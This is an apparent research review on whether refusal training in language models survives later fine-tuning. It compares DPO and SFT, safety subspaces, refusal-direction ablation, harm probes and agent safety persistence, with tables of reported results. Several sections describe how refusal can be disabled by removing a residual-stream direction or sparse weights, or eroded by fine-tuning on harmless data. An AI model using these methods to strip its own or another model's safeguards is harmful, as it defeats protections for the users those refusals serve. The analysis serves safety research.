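Suppose the log-odds of refusal depend on two weights, with gradient $g=(1,1)$. One safety run changes the weights by $(4,0)$ and another by $(2,2)$, so both raise the log-odds by 4. Later training that changes the weights by $(-1,-1)$ lowers the log-odds by 2 in both models, so the concentrated update is no easier to undo than the spread-out one. Whether refusal survives depends on how high the log-odds were before the later training and how much that training lowers them. In a real network $g$ changes as the weights move, so concentration might make a difference, but experiments would have to show that it does.

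A small update isn't necessarily fragile either. Because Tülu 3 8B has 8 billion weights, a random update ten times as long as its DPO update would typically cancel or reinforce only about 0.01 per cent of it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites consistent results from Peng and colleagues, who found that random changes to the weights left safety intact within a certain range, whereas fine-tuning moved the weights out of that range.

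The number of tokens a change affects also doesn't determine how easily it is undone. A habit of answering in French affects nearly every token, but a little training on English answers could end it. A refusal that depends on its opening words could survive much longer if later training never affects those words.

### Removing weights or directions tied to refusal

Two studies from 2024 did much to establish the view that safety training is fragile. Wei and colleagues found sparse regions of the weights whose removal weakens a model's safety. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a more recent result by Li and Kim, who trace refusal to a small fraction of neurons.

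These interventions show that someone who has the weights and knows what to look for can disable refusal, but not that ordinary later training damages refusal in the same place. According to Ponkshe and colleagues' summary, freezing the sparse regions during fine-tuning was not enough to keep models safe. The linear formula suggests that this is because later training can still lower the log-odds of refusal through any unfrozen weight for which $g$ is not zero.

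How easily refusal can be removed also depends on the training responses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Shairah and colleagues in which models trained to give longer justifications for their refusals were more resistant to removal of the refusal direction. Because the 2024 studies used finished chat models, we cannot use them to separate the effect of a preference loss from that of the data or of SFT.

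### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

If safety occupied its own set of directions, developers could protect those directions during later training and let the rest change. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the leading directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the leading quarter of those directions or, as a control, in a random quarter.

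Directions specific to safety should matter for the harmful training but not for the mathematics training. The table gives the share of each fine-tuning effect that remained, calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Mathematics gain, leading directions (%) | Mathematics gain, random directions (%) | Rise in harmfulness, leading directions (%) | Rise in harmfulness, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
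| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect learning in general. This fits the two smallest models well. In the other three, the leading directions helped harmful training much more than they helped mathematics, so they may be partly specific to safety. The mathematics shares are rough, especially for Qwen2.5 7B, whose accuracy rose by only seven points. Even in these three models, when the training data mixed harmful answers with mathematics, removing the leading directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy.

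They repeated these tests on a Llama 3.2 1B model they had made safer with DPO alone, and reported the same pattern. So there is no sign that DPO puts safety in a more separable part of the model than other training does.

They also found that the activations from harmful and harmless prompts span overlapping subspaces. A single direction could still control refusal. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, and harmless prompts give $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Each set spans the whole plane, so the subspaces overlap completely, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

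*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that alignment is concentrated in a few directions to which the outputs are very sensitive, and that later training curves towards these directions even if it starts at right angles to them. In its analysis, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

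*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives only limited support to the first part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most sensitive direction in each weight matrix accounted for an average of 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for answers to science questions. But refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, and similar texts give similar gradients. The measurements were also taken before the researchers' own safety training, which cut the sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers.

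After later fine-tuning on harmless data, sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues interpret this rise as the mechanism that breaks safety, but it could equally be a consequence of safety breaking. This is because they measured sensitivity with gradients of the log-probability of refusals, and these gradients grow as refusals become less likely.

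### Signs of harmfulness deep into a response

Aligned models often continue a harmful answer once it has begun, which fits with safety training being concentrated on early tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models still detect that the text is harmful. They gave chat models harmful answers of up to 2,500 tokens to continue. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3 per cent of cases on each of four sets of harmful requests. A version trained to recover from harmful openings refused in 47 to 61 per cent of cases.

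The researchers then inserted the assistant header, the short marker that normally marks the start of a chat model's reply, into the middle of the response. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the header distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5 per cent accuracy across several model families. When the researchers used the probe to stop harmful responses, it worked in nearly all cases at every length tested. The state at the last ordinary output token was much less informative. Ponkshe and colleagues took their main activation measurements at the last generated token, which may be one reason they found so little separation.

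A successful probe shows that the information is present, but safety training may not have put it there. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a probe might succeed on any model that represents the topic of a text. The models' own behaviour is more telling. When they continued from the inserted header, most well-aligned models began to refuse on their own in over 95 per cent of cases. The header recreates the start of a reply, where models have learned to refuse. Refusal therefore seems tied to that position, although the information it needs remains available much later.

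The probe still worked in less aligned models, including a DeepSeek reasoning model, although the inserted header produced fewer refusals in them. The method also kept working after further fine-tuning, both harmless and harmful. A model can therefore lose its refusals but keep the internal distinction they depended on. Similarly, DPO in GPT-2 reduced toxic output but left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

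Guo, Chen and colleagues found something similar after fine-tuning on harmless data. A signal for refusal still built up through the layers of Llama 3.1, but a signal for compliance became stronger. Safety lost this way can also be easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each response with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one model and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another.

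### Durability depends on the later training

A small amount of harmless data is often enough to erode safety, but the number of examples is a poor measure of how severe the later training was. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of unsafe answers from 0 to 59.6 per cent in a Llama 3.1 model with extensive safety training. It also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 63.1 to 47.2. With LoRA, 100 harmless examples raised the share of unsafe answers only to 11.0 per cent, and the MMLU score did not fall. Full fine-tuning evidently damaged the model in general, though it hurt safety most.

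The loss used in later training also affects how much alignment changes. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared SFT and RLVR as ways of adapting four chat models to new tasks. Measures of alignment changed by 1.53 percentage points on average after RLVR and considerably more after SFT.

Ji and colleagues (2025) proposed the broader hypothesis that aligned models are elastic and tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) looked for this effect by training models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept their level of misalignment from the end of post-training and did not drift back to the level from the end of pretraining. Elasticity therefore does not always occur, although this result provides little evidence about how refusals hold up under harsher fine-tuning.

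Safety training that changes more than the opening tokens can still be undone. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used SFT to train one copy of Mistral 7B on ordinary refusals and another on responses that begin harmfully and then recover. The two models gave harmful answers to 18.3 and 18.9 per cent of test requests, respectively. After further training on 10,000 harmless examples, those rates rose to 73.2 and 74.9 per cent. The recovery training may not have affected enough of the response to matter, but the models began about equally safe and deteriorated by similar amounts, so the result doesn't support the idea that concentration on early tokens caused the loss.

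The wording of refusals had a larger effect. Mistral ended at 86.5 per cent when the same group used a small stock of fixed refusals, and at 70.1 per cent when the responses explained why each request was harmful. Fixed refusals were quick to learn, and in a separate test on Llama 3 8B they produced gradients about eight times as large as those from natural responses. The researchers suggest that responses the model would rarely write by itself are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Across their SFT runs, however, the correlation between how unlikely the safety responses were and how much safety declined was only 0.28.

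### Safety training that lasted in agents

The best evidence that preference training can last comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO for both the safety training and the later helpfulness training. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark that has 144 of them and simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, so safety means taking care rather than refusing. In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a medicine without giving the new amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the amount and entered it in the record before safety training, but asked the user for it afterwards.

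Plaut trained four models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once. Half of the tasks served for training and the other half for testing, and a different model from the one that had labelled the training data scored the results. To measure what survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{safety persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

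Here $S$ is the model trained on safety, $H$ is the model trained on helpfulness, and $S,H$ is the model trained on safety and then on helpfulness. If their safety scores were 2.5, 1.5 and 2.3, persistence would be $0.8/1.0$, or 80 per cent. Persistence for helpfulness is calculated the same way, with the two goals swapped.

| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 (%) | Safety kept, β = 0.1 (%) | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 (%) | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 (%) |
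|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 89 | −10 | −21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79 | 64 | 24 | 27 |
| Phi 4 14B | 76 | 78 | 40 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | 105 | −12 | 1 |
| Average | 84 | 84 | 11 | 4 |

Helpfulness training left safety largely intact in every model, but safety training mostly undid helpfulness. (Figures below 0 or above 100 per cent are probably noise.) All the training used DPO, so the loss function alone cannot explain why only one of the changes lasted.

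One possible reason is that the two stages did not oppose each other equally. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated in the training data, so the helpfulness pairs provided little direct training towards unsafe behaviour. In the linear formula, $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ would then be small. But across all the training orders, larger gains in safety still went with larger losses in helpfulness ($R^2=0.77$), and training on both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off.

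Plaut also considers the possibility that the helpfulness training was ineffective, and does not rule it out. The KL penalty is a less likely explanation. It penalised the second stage for moving away from the safety-trained model, but it penalised the first stage equally for moving away from the original model, and the first stage still changed behaviour far more. All the runs used LoRA, which also protected refusals in Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiments, so full fine-tuning might have erased more of the safety training. No run used SFT for the safety training, so the result shows that the effects of preference training can last but doesn't establish that they last longer than those of SFT.

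### DPO and SFT at equal safety

If the preference loss made safety fragile, a DPO model should lose more safety during later fine-tuning than an SFT model that started equally safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B additional safety training with SFT or DPO until it gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions.

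| Safety training added | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after 100 harmless examples (%) | Unsafe after 5,000 harmless examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 0 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

After 100 examples, the DPO model falls between the two SFT models, which are 26 points apart. After 5,000 examples, it is almost level with the better SFT model. These results don't suggest that DPO is more fragile than SFT.

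The SFT and DPO runs are only loosely matched, though. The SFT runs made five passes through their data, while the DPO run made two, and the SFT learning rate was 20 times higher. The SFT runs trained on refusals written by GPT-4o. The DPO run trained on preference pairs, but the researchers do not give the number or source of these pairs. They describe the DPO run's starting model only as "the base model".

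Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also report both methods, but their SFT and DPO runs differ more in setup. The SFT run started from pretrained Mistral 7B, while the DPO run started from an instruction-tuned version and used a different set of harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 18.3 to 73.2 per cent after SFT on ordinary refusals and from 0.1 to 75.4 per cent after DPO. The share rose more in the DPO run because that model started out safer, but the final shares were similar. The starting model made a much bigger difference to the final share, since Vicuna 7B ended at 48.5 per cent with the same preference data.

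Earlier results give little reason to expect a difference between preference optimization and SFT, because the gradient argument of Lyu and colleagues applies to both losses and rank-one safety training also works with SFT.

A closer comparison would also have to account for differences between models that both score zero in the table. A model whose log-odds of refusal are 7 on every request gives an unsafe answer about once in 1,100 requests, and a model whose log-odds are 14 does so about once in 1.2 million, so a test with a few hundred requests would probably record 0 per cent for both. If later training lowers the log-odds by 8, the first model answers 73 per cent of harmful requests and the second 0.2 per cent. Two models are equally safe before the later training only if their probabilities of refusal match, and neither group reports those probabilities.
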